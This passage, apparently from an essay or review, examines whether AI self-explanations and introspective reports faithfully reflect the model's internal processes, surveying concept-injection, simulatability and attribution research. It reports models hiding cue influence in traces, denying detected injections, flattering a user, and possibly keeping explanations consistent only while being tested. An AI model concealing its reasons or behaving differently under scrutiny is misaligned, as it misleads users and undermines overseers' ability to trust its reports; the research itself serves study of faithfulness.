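An omission misleads people when they expect the picture to show what is missing. A black-and-white photograph of the red car doesn't show its colour. It is less rich than a colour photograph, in Abell's sense, but it doesn't misrepresent the car, because viewers can see that it is black and white and don't conclude that the car was grey. If someone takes a colour photograph of the street and turns only the car grey, the picture leaves out the same fact, but most viewers will believe that the car was grey.

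Zaman and Srivastava in effect treat a trace that omits a hint like a black-and-white photograph, which leaves out a car's colour without claiming that the car is grey. That is fair if the reader treats the trace as rough work, or knows that this model's traces don't report such influences. But someone who reads the trace as the model's reasons for choosing D would be misled. It argues for D from biology, which suggests that the argument was enough, and nothing in the text warns that it would have looked much the same whether or not a professor's opinion had decided the answer.

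Anyone can see that a black-and-white photograph leaves out colour, but it is also hard for readers to learn what a trace leaves out. How often traces mention a hint varies with the model, the type of hint and even whether the hint was right. This rate matters a great deal for interpreting a trace that doesn't mention one. In the earlier example of job applications, age drives 20% of rejections. Suppose that explanations never cite age when it played no part.

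| How often explanations cite age when it drove the rejection | Chance that age drove a rejection whose explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|
| Never | 20% |
| 39% of the time | 13% |
| 95% of the time | 1% |

If explanations never mention age, an applicant can't learn from its absence whether age affected her result. If they mention age in 39% of the cases where it changed the answer, the rate reported for DeepSeek-R1 and its hints, its absence is only weak evidence that age didn't matter, while at 95% it is strong evidence. An applicant who has only the explanation can't tell which rate applies to her, so whoever runs the system would have to measure the rate and publish it.

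## Does a self-explanation track the model's internal process?

Most of the tests so far edit the trace or the question. A test closer to the photograph analogy would leave the text unchanged, alter the model's internal process, and check whether its self-explanation changes too. The explanation should also change for the right reason. Walton's second condition was independence from the maker's beliefs, so we first need to ask whose beliefs could influence a model's explanation.

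### Who plays the painter?

The developers mostly don't play the painter's role, just as the programmers don't in Magnus's case of the generated Lincoln. They have no opinion about why their model rejected a particular job applicant, so no such opinion can shape its explanation. They do play that role when a model describes itself in general terms. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to. If they had changed the architecture and forgotten to update the training data, the model would still have said this.

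Raters see a model's explanation but not the computation behind it. If they give higher marks to explanations that sound like a careful expert's, training favours whatever they expect a good explanation to contain, whether or not it matches the computation. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) note in *Self-Interpretability* that researchers widely consider it unsafe to train advanced models directly on their reasoning traces, because this could give the models an incentive to deceive.

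When a model adds numbers with a lookup table and then describes carrying the one, that description may come from the model's representation of itself and its reader, which is the best candidate. The surrounding text can also influence such reports. *Counterfactual Self Reports Not Well Posed* (2026) describes a test in which researchers altered the activations of three open models and asked them for reports about emotion-like states. Examples from the wrong source pulled the reports towards the answers in those examples, even though the alteration stayed the same.

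But we can't require an explanation to be independent of everything the model represents about itself. Under Lindsey's definition of introspection, the model must represent something about its own state before putting it into words, rather than just output whatever word that state makes most likely. By Walton's standard, that makes introspection more like a painting. It could still be good evidence, as Harold's paintings are, if the representation changes whenever the process does. The test should therefore hold fixed only the beliefs that the process can't change, such as beliefs about what schools teach about addition.

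### Is an explanation testimony?

The philosophers Cavedon-Taylor and Regina Rini, who writes about deepfakes, hold that viewers get perceptual knowledge from photographs but only testimonial knowledge from paintings. Viewers can learn things from a photograph that the photographer didn't know, whereas a painting can only pass on what the painter knew, and viewers have to rely on the painter's skill and honesty. Rini suggests that photographs may already have become mere testimony, because any of them might be fake and we have to trust whoever shows it to us.

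Magnus replies that this confuses how far we should trust a picture by default with whether its content depends on what its maker believed. Official blueprints are nearly always accurate, so it makes sense to trust them, but a blueprint still shows what the drafter believed. We may need someone's word that a picture is a photograph without needing anyone's word about what it shows. We can also investigate where the picture came from instead of trusting the person who presents it.

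Investigators with the raw logs can often establish that a model wrote an explanation and that nobody edited it. It is usually harder to establish whether the explanation accurately describes the process that produced the answer. Proof that the model wrote it doesn't settle this, just as a genuine signature on a confession doesn't prove that the signer committed the crime.

If a self-explanation is testimony, its reader needs evidence of both self-knowledge and honesty. Information about the process might never reach the computation that writes the explanation, or it might get there and the model might still write something else. We often assume that people have self-knowledge, since someone who sincerely says that her foot hurts is rarely mistaken, but we can't assume this of a model. Honesty would not help a model explain how it added 36 and 59 if it had no information about the process.

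### Planting a thought

Psychologists can't set a particular representation in someone's brain and then ask about it. As *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out, they have to work through what the person sees or hears. Researchers can do it directly with a language model, and Lindsey did so in experiments that Anthropic first published in October 2025. They test what Lindsey calls grounding, which is close to explanation-on-process dependence. The main experiment works like this:

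1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and record its activations just before it replies.
2. Subtract the average activations for other words. The remaining numbers roughly represent the concept of bread.
3. In a new conversation, explain that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model, and ask whether it detects one.
4. Add the numbers for "bread" to the model's activations from just before the question until the end of its reply.

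A trial counted as a success if the model gave a coherent reply, said that it noticed a thought, named the right concept, and noticed the thought before it wrote the word. Without the last requirement, a model could start writing about bread and then infer the injected thought from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly released Claude models never claimed to detect a thought. This suggests a low false-alarm rate, though a model with a true rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 100 trials.

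An injected concept can influence a model's text without the model reporting it. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to reply "bread" to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models normally called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept "bread" into the activations for the sentence before the reply, Opus 4.1 more often claimed that it had meant to say the word, and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the concept after the reply had no such effect. The model's claim therefore depended on its earlier internal state, but it was wrong about where the word came from.

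*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports similar experiments on three versions of Google's Gemma3-27B. The base model had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. In the third version, the researchers removed a direction in the activations associated with refusing requests. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two, assuming that half of all trials contain an injection.

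| Version of the model | Says "yes" after an injection | Says "yes" without one | Chance of an injection if it says "yes" | Chance of an injection if it says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | About 40% | 42.3% | 49% | 51% |
| Assistant | 10.8% | 0% | Close to 100% | 47% |
| Assistant, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 90% | 28% |

The base model's answers give no evidence about whether an injection occurred. A "yes" from the assistant is strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" is hardly evidence against one. In the third version, which has the refusal direction removed, "no" is much more informative and "yes" slightly less so. False alarms would matter more if injections were rare. With an injection in 1 trial out of 100, only about 8% of the third version's "yes" answers would be right.

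The assistant evidently had information about injections that it didn't report. The researchers found that an injected concept activates many features that switch off other features, which normally favour the answer "No". In a test with a stronger injection, returning the switched-off features to their normal values cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.

Other models also seem to have information about their internal states that they don't report. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which by default denied that anything had happened. Detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The document had no information about which trials contained an injection, so that information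 must have come from inside the model. The original denials weren't necessarily dishonest, since training may have taught the model that "no" is the correct answer to such questions, but they would mislead a reader as much as a lie would.

### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

Altering a model's activations might make it answer "yes" to any question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports an apparent detection accuracy of 97.3% for strong injections in the earliest layer, but these injections shifted the model towards "yes" on every yes-or-no question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes the same problem in small models, using control questions such as "Is the Moon made of green cheese?" Lindsey ran a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain that model's reports of detecting injections.

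A bias toward answering "yes" could still be specific to strange questions about minds. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, on 821 concepts. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so of itself. Even at a layer and strength where these rates differed, it said 29% of the time that it could feel having hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often when asked about its own injection, so they conclude that some detection is genuine. That seems right, but the raw rate of "yes" answers to that question, which reached 53.9% at the best layer, probably overstates how often the model detects an injection.

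Qwen was much worse at identifying the injected concept, naming it correctly in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer. About three-quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began its reply, detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. Some correct names probably appear only because the ongoing injection makes that word more likely. The forum post *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* calls this causal bypassing, meaning that the intervention produces an accurate report that doesn't depend on the state it describes.

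*Did I See It or Think It?* (November 2026) found an even wider gap in models that also process images. One of these models, Qwen3-VL-8B, detected 61% of injected concepts and 9% of random injections, with no false alarms. But it named the right concept in only 3.3% of trials, less often than under the same kind of injection when it wasn't asked about its thoughts.

These models resemble a smoke alarm, which depends on smoke and is good evidence of it, but doesn't indicate what is burning. When a model writes "I detect an injected thought about apples," the claim that it detected an injected thought has much support, but the claim that the thought was about apples does not.

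In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added "gaslight" trials, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but nothing was injected into its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections too. Even when "manipulated text" was an available answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish it from an injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting only that something is irregular, rather than an injection specifically.

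They also argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a representation of another representation. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers grew too large would not qualify, however reliable it was. That requirement is reasonable for introspection, but a report can be evidence without meeting it. Such a rule would be useful in the same way as Walton's description machine, which is useful even though it doesn't understand houses. The gaslight trials matter for a different reason, which is that a report of an "injected thought" indicates only that something is odd.

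### Training in a set of preferences

A user is more likely to ask what drove a decision than whether someone has tampered with the model's activations. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a condo. Each character cared about five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each attribute had a random decision weight from −100 to 100. The training data included 50 choices per character but not the weights.

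The researchers used each model's choices between new options to estimate the decision weights it had learnt. In separate conversations, they asked the model to state those weights. It couldn't infer them from its earlier choices, which weren't in the conversation, or guess them from common sense, because a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. As a further check, they put the same questions to the original models, which hadn't been trained on the characters' choices.

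| Correlation between stated and actual decision weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80. The further training also helped with preferences that the models had not been trained to have. When the models chose for new characters, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

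The results rule out simple guesswork, but they don't show that the models' reports depend on the process they describe. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on the choices might also have taught the models to state the right numbers. The decisions and the reports would then match because the same training produced both, and later changing the decisions in some other way might leave the reports unchanged.

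Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for this difference inside Qwen3-32B. Early in training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only about 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never been trained on reports. The model therefore learned to make the intended choices before its reports became accurate.

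They then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, where 1 would mean identical patterns. They also tested the models on one task with only the components that mattered most for the other switched on. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the training's effect.

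This suggests that in the accurate models, the choice and the report draw on the same stored preference. They still have a common cause, but this doesn't undermine the report as evidence of the preference, because the report describes that preference.

The method can't yet certify a particular model because the two groups' scores overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives true reports through a process unconnected to its decisions. Lewis's blind man is a similar case, since his electrodes happened to give him a visual experience that matched the landscape in front of him.

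### Could anyone else have guessed it?

You usually know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you say. Philosophers call this privileged access. A model lacks it if its self-reports come from general knowledge or its own output. A good test is to give another model the same text and see whether it describes the first model as accurately.

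*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a case that fails this test. A model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified the temperature setting it had used. A different model could infer the temperature just as accurately from the same prompt and sentence, so the correct answer did not require introspection.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues found no such advantage for grammar, where models' judgements about sentences matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Lindsey also cites Song and colleagues' objection that models are best at predicting models similar to themselves. Since a model is most similar to itself, its advantage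 over an outsider may not come from examining its own processing.

Earlier researchers computed labels from a model's activations, asked the model to predict them from examples, and took success as a sign of introspection. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the input predicted the labels at least as well. When they made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model did little better than always guessing the most common label.

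A self-report may be accurate even if an outsider could match it. The temperature report does depend on the temperature, through the sentence the model wrote. But anyone who read that sentence could have worked out the temperature, so the self-report adds no information. Inferring from the output would also fail when the output gives no evidence of the internal process, as in the addition example.

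### Accurate until someone changes the neuron

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report how active a particular neuron had been at a particular word. After ordinary training, the reports were accurate on new text. They then replaced the neuron's activity with a different value while the model was running. For neurons in the later layers, the reports were generally unrelated to the new value unless the word came at the very end of the text. The model had learnt to predict the neuron's normal activity instead of detecting its actual activity.

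Some early-layer neurons did better, with correlations of up to 0.86 between the reported value and the replacement value. For the rest, Tang and colleagues also replaced the neuron's activity with random values during training and required the model to report the replacement. This fixed most of the problem and made the reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, where guessing from the words works less well. The ability carried over to new positions in a text, but not to neurons or layers left out of the training.

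## Does the explanation predict what the model would do in other cases?

Anyone who can use a model can ask it another question and see whether its explanation still fits, while few readers can change a neuron inside it. For example, the small model judged 97 to be prime because it ends in 7. The explanation "numbers ending in 7 are prime" predicts that the model will also answer "yes" for 27. The explanation based on divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 predicts "no", because 27 is divisible by 3. The model answers "yes", which fits the first explanation but not the second. Asking about 77 would not have distinguished them, because both predict "yes".

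An explanation has counterfactual simulatability to the extent that it helps a reader predict the model's answers to altered inputs. The reader can be a person or another model.

### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

Many answers are easy to predict without any explanation, so the score needs a baseline. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, have a reader predict each answer twice, first from the original question and answer alone, and then with the explanation as well. They call their score normalised simulatability gain:

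NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a reader gets 700 of 1,000 predictions right without explanations and 790 right with them. Accuracy rises by 9 percentage points. Mistakes fall from 300 to 210, so NSG is 90/300, or 30%. A score of zero means the explanations made no difference overall, and a negative score means they misled the reader.

The researchers created the altered inputs by turning real tables of data into short descriptions. For example, two patients might differ only in age. If a model predicts heart disease for only one of them, age made the difference, and a faithful explanation should have included it. Matched cases differed in at most two features. This similarity matters because less similar questions test other things. In an example from earlier work, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. To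 predict its answer about a pea and a dollar bill, the reader also has to guess the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 matched pairs from seven datasets about health, business and ethics, with five models as readers. Explanations from every model improved the readers' accuracy on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gives an NSG of 11 to 37%. But 5 to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

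Some errors are unavoidable because models can answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect reader would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, but the measured score was 35.6%, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the matched case changed education or occupation, but not if it changed sex, race or age, so these explanations did not seem to be mainly concealing social bias.

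### Information about the task and information about the model

An explanation may help a reader predict a model's answers because it reveals how that model decides, or because it contains useful facts about the problem. To separate the two, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The replacements helped almost as much. For the GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations, and the gap was smaller for the other four families. Mayne and colleagues take the gap as evidence of privileged access. It does suggest that the explanations contain something specific to the model, but about nine-tenths of their predictive value remains when a different model writes them.

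*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reports a similar pattern for reasoning traces. Its reader, GPT-5-mini, predicted how three small models would answer a second question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 18 to 24 |
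| Most influential sentence in the passage, quoted in a fixed template | 10 to 17 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Most influential evidence, rewritten fluently by another model | 2 |
| Most influential word or phrase | −1 to 1 |

Fluent rewriting removed most of the benefit of quoting the sentence, so readability doesn't make an explanation predictive. Traces did best, but one model's traces also helped predict the other models' answers. Llama's traces added 24 points when the reader predicted Llama's answers and 18 on average when it predicted the others'. For instance, a trace may note that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which helps predict any competent model's answer about the latter.

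The reader may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that infers people's occupations from their biographies. The classifiers were wrong on half of the test cases, so a reader that always chose the correct label would have scored 50%. On several datasets, readers scored over 70% from the task description and the list of labels alone, apparently because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

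One remedy is to hide the meaning of the labels, so that the reader has to predict "Class_0" instead of "surgeon". But Poché and colleagues found that the best explanation was then just the word "surgeon", which revealed what Class_0 meant but nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such an explanation as a baseline, using several readers, and testing more cases that the classifier gets wrong. The last recommendation is especially important because a reader who knows the right answer doesn't need an explanation to predict a model that is usually right.

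### Human readers

People gain much less from explanations than models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could be due to chance, and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. When models made the predictions in the wider experiment, explanations added about 15 percentage points to a strong model's accuracy and about 30 to a weaker one's.

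The volunteers' notes help explain this. Volunteers did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. But some abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer concluded from this that the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

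The model reader agreed with the volunteers on only about 60% of the questions they answered, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A high score from model readers is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help a person. The gain in confidence is also worrying, because a reader who becomes more certain without becoming more accurate may be worse off than one with no explanation.

### Unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations

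Most of these tests use short questions with a fixed set of answers. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, which looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses to real users' prompts. To investigate the causes, an investigator model edits the prompt in several ways, collects responses to each version, and measures how often the behaviour occurs.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently misled it.

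CHIVE turns each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. False claims are hard to spot because the investigator thought each one plausible enough to test.

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to evaluate three interpretability tools that describe a model's activations, and found that none helped a reader predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims whose edits had changed the behaviour.

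The researchers also trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. The models' predictions improved on new kinds of prompt and on hint tests, which were not part of the training. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did, so the models had learnt facts that an outsider could learn too. Training models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

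### Asking the model what would change its answer

A model can also make the prediction itself. A doctor whose patient has a systolic blood pressure of 135 might ask the model what would have to change for it to classify the patient as low-risk. If the model answers "a blood pressure of 110", that answer is a self-generated counterfactual explanation. It is valid if the model classifies the patient as low-risk when given the altered case in a new conversation. It is minimal if no smaller change would produce that classification.

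Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested both properties in seven models. They used simplified tasks about income, house prices and heart disease, each with two to four features and fewer than 2,000 possible cases. This let them collect a model's answer to every case and find the smallest change to each case that would have altered the answer.

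| | Asked for any change that works | Asked for the smallest change that works |
|---|---|---|
| Valid changes, income task | 97% | 36% |
| Smallest valid change found, all tasks | 3% | 15% |

When the models could choose any change, they tended to choose a huge one. Asked how to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 in 46% of cases chose the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. That answer is valid, but it reveals little about where the model's threshold lies. When the models had to find the smallest change, they usually changed too little to alter their answer. A doctor who believed such an explanation might aim for a blood pressure that the model would still classify as high-risk.

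For Llama 3.3 70B on the income task, 91.4% of the invalid changes remained invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question, so unstable answers were not the main cause. The models also made no attempt in their traces to work out how they would answer the altered case.

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) ran a similar test with text. They gave a model a problem about a box of sweets weighing 16 pounds and asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. The model changed the first quantity of jelly beans from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and the model answered 26. On maths problems like this one, most of the seven models produced valid changes less than 10% of the time. This result reflects arithmetic ability as much as self-explanation, because a model that can't reliably solve the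 revised problem can't reliably aim for a particular answer.

The model also needs to answer the altered case in a new conversation, because the earlier one shows it which answer it is supposed to give. On the maths problems, Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that many more changes counted as valid when the earlier conversation was still in view.

### Training traces to be predictive

If prediction measures the quality of an explanation, developers can also train for it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, describe a method that works roughly like this:

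1. Ask the model a question with a planted cue, such as the user's opinion, and again without it.
2. Show a second model the trace and answer from the version with the cue, and have it predict the answer to the version without.
3. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its trace to say whether the cue influenced it, and try again up to ten times.
4. Train the first model to write traces that lead to correct predictions and to avoid those that don't.

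The training penalises the model when its trace hides that it followed the cue or falsely claims that it did, but not for following the cue itself. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of cue-driven answers that a reader could identify from the trace rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. The improvement extended to kinds of cue not used in training. Rewriting the traces was also about five times as efficient as rewarding the model for producing good ones.

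In one example, a user describes a woman who ate the last donut although her husband had said he was saving it, and adds that this doesn't seem wrong. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion in its trace and agreed, but the only reason it gave was that eating the donut was a minor matter. After training, it first argued that she had been inconsiderate, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and agreed anyway. The model was still flattering the user, but a reader could now see that it was doing so.

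The method helped much less with cues that argue against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. The score for these cues combines the share of influenced answers that the reader catches with the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears, and is zero if the reader gives every answer the same verdict. It rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option.

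Karvonen and colleagues observed that this method's 35-point improvement on hints shrank to about 2 points on more general questions. On two of the four sets of general questions, the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better traces. Hase and Potts trained separately for hints and for general questions, and found that training for one did not improve results on the other. The models seem to have learnt to report particular kinds of influence rather than to explain themselves in general.

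### Agreement between words and behaviour

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that tests like these measure self-consistency, because they compare a model's outputs with each other and not with the process inside the model. An answer and its explanation could agree even if the parts of the network that produce them had nothing in common. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

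The addition example supports them. A model that uses a lookup table but claims to carry the one will still get most sums right, so a reader who believes the false claim will predict those answers correctly. Only testing sums on which the two methods give different answers could reveal that the claim is false, just as testing 27 did for the explanation about prime numbers. If two processes give the same answers to all possible inputs, no test of this kind can tell them apart.

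Self-consistency may not even be necessary for faithfulness. "I remembered this answer from a textbook" might be a faithful explanation, but it would hardly help anyone predict the answer to a different question. A model might also truthfully report the method it used this time and then use another method next time. A failed prediction counts against an explanation only if the explanation implied something about the new case, as GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures clearly did.

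Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models for self-consistency. They treat faithful self-description as one kind of consistency, in which a model's account of its behaviour must match that behaviour over many inputs. They accept that such a match "does not, by itself, guarantee transparency or honesty", but argue that it gives auditors something to check and that a false story becomes harder for a deceptive model to maintain as the range of inputs grows.

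This is a good reply for people who care mainly about behaviour. A rejected job applicant wants to know whether she would have been accepted at a different age, and may not care which part of the network was responsible. The reply is weaker against a model that can recognise a test, because it could keep its explanations consistent only while someone was checking. Pres and colleagues raise a related worry that training for consistency might help a model understand itself better and so anticipate oversight. If a model wrongly says that it ignores age, such training could also either correct the statement or make it true. Both would be improvements, but only correcting the statement would make the model better at explaining what it already does.

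### From a good average to a single explanation

NSG is an average that evaluates a method of producing explanations, but a user usually has to decide whether to believe a single explanation. In the example with 1,000 predictions, explanations raised the number of correct predictions from 700 to 790. They might have corrected 90 mistakes and caused none, or corrected 160 and caused 70. NSG is 30% in both cases, but in the second, explanations turned one in ten correct predictions into mistakes. The user therefore needs to know how often explanations cause mistakes, as well as the average.

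The average also depends on which explanations it covers. In the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, NSG across all models was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations gave no detectable help or made predictions worse. The insurer's rule of using the narrowest type of picture with a known track record works here too, so a user with an explanation of a diabetes prediction should look at that model's record on diabetes rather than its overall record.

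Even a good record covers only conditions like those tested. Reliability, in Abell's sense, depends on how easily the model could have given the same explanation if that explanation were false. The record may not show how easily this could happen if the model later has a reason to mislead. Mayne and colleagues say they don't know how faithfulness in harmless settings relates to faithfulness when a model is trying to hide its reasoning, and that average faithfulness may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

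For an important decision, people can often test the model's explanation directly instead of relying on how accurate its explanations are on average. If, according to the model's explanation, an applicant's age made no difference, the employer can change the age on her application and run the model again several times. The explanation is still useful for choosing which of the many possible changes to try first.

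## How perturbation-based metrics compare

A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output, often shown as highlighted words or a heat map over a picture. Researchers usually test these explanations, too, by changing what they cite and running the model again. A perturbation-based metric scores an explanation by how much the output changes when someone alters the input or an internal part of the model. Most of these metrics test whether the output depends on what the explanation cites, whereas a photograph is good evidence because the picture depends on the scene.

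### Removing what the explanation cites

Suppose a model reads the film review "Terrible pacing and a dull script. 1/5 stars" and gives a probability of 0.90 that it is negative. An attribution method cites "terrible" and "dull" as the most influential words. Without those two words, the probability falls to 0.30. With only those two words, it is 0.80. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, define two scores:

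- comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the cited words) = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60
- sufficiency = p(full text) − p(cited words only) = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10

A high comprehensiveness score means the answer relied on the cited words. A low sufficiency score means those words were nearly enough by themselves to produce the answer, so "sufficiency gap" is a clearer name.

An explanation that cites the whole review has a sufficiency gap of zero and usually high comprehensiveness, so comparisons are fair only between explanations of similar length. DeYoung and colleagues therefore test the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and average the results. They also score words chosen at random. The table shows their results for film reviews. In the last column, 1 means perfect agreement with the words people highlighted.

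| Method for scoring words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME scored highest on both faithfulness measures but agreed with people hardly more than random choices did. Attention agreed with people most. LIME's high faithfulness scores are unsurprising, because it works by altering the input many times and fitting a simple model to the outputs, and the test also alters the input.

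For pictures, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, remove pixels in order from most to least important and plot the probability of the original answer. The deletion score is the area under this curve:

deletion = ∫₀¹ p(original answer | most important fraction t of pixels removed) dt

A low deletion score is good because it means the probability fell quickly. The insertion score is the area under the opposite curve, which starts from a blank or blurred picture and adds the most important pixels first, so a high score is good. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) gives the example of a picture of an albatross with a deletion score of 0.27, meaning that about 27% of the pixels had to be removed before the model stopped recognising the bird. That reading is exact only if the probability stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0.

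Petsiuk and colleagues prefer these scores to comparing a heat map with hand-drawn boxes around objects. If a model recognises a car partly from the road beneath it, a correct heat map will highlight the road, but a comparison with the box around the car will count that as an error.

These metrics use only the order of the attributions. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, also tests whether the numbers predict the size of each change:

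infidelity = average over changes I of [ Σ φᵢIᵢ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²

Here f is the model's output, x is the input, I is a change to the input and φᵢ is the attribution for part i. Suppose each word counts as 1 when present and 0 when deleted, and the attributions are 0.5 for "terrible" and 0.2 for "dull". Their sum, 0.7, is the predicted drop in probability when both words are deleted. If the probability falls by 0.6, the squared error is 0.01. Infidelity is the average of such errors over many changes, and lower is better.

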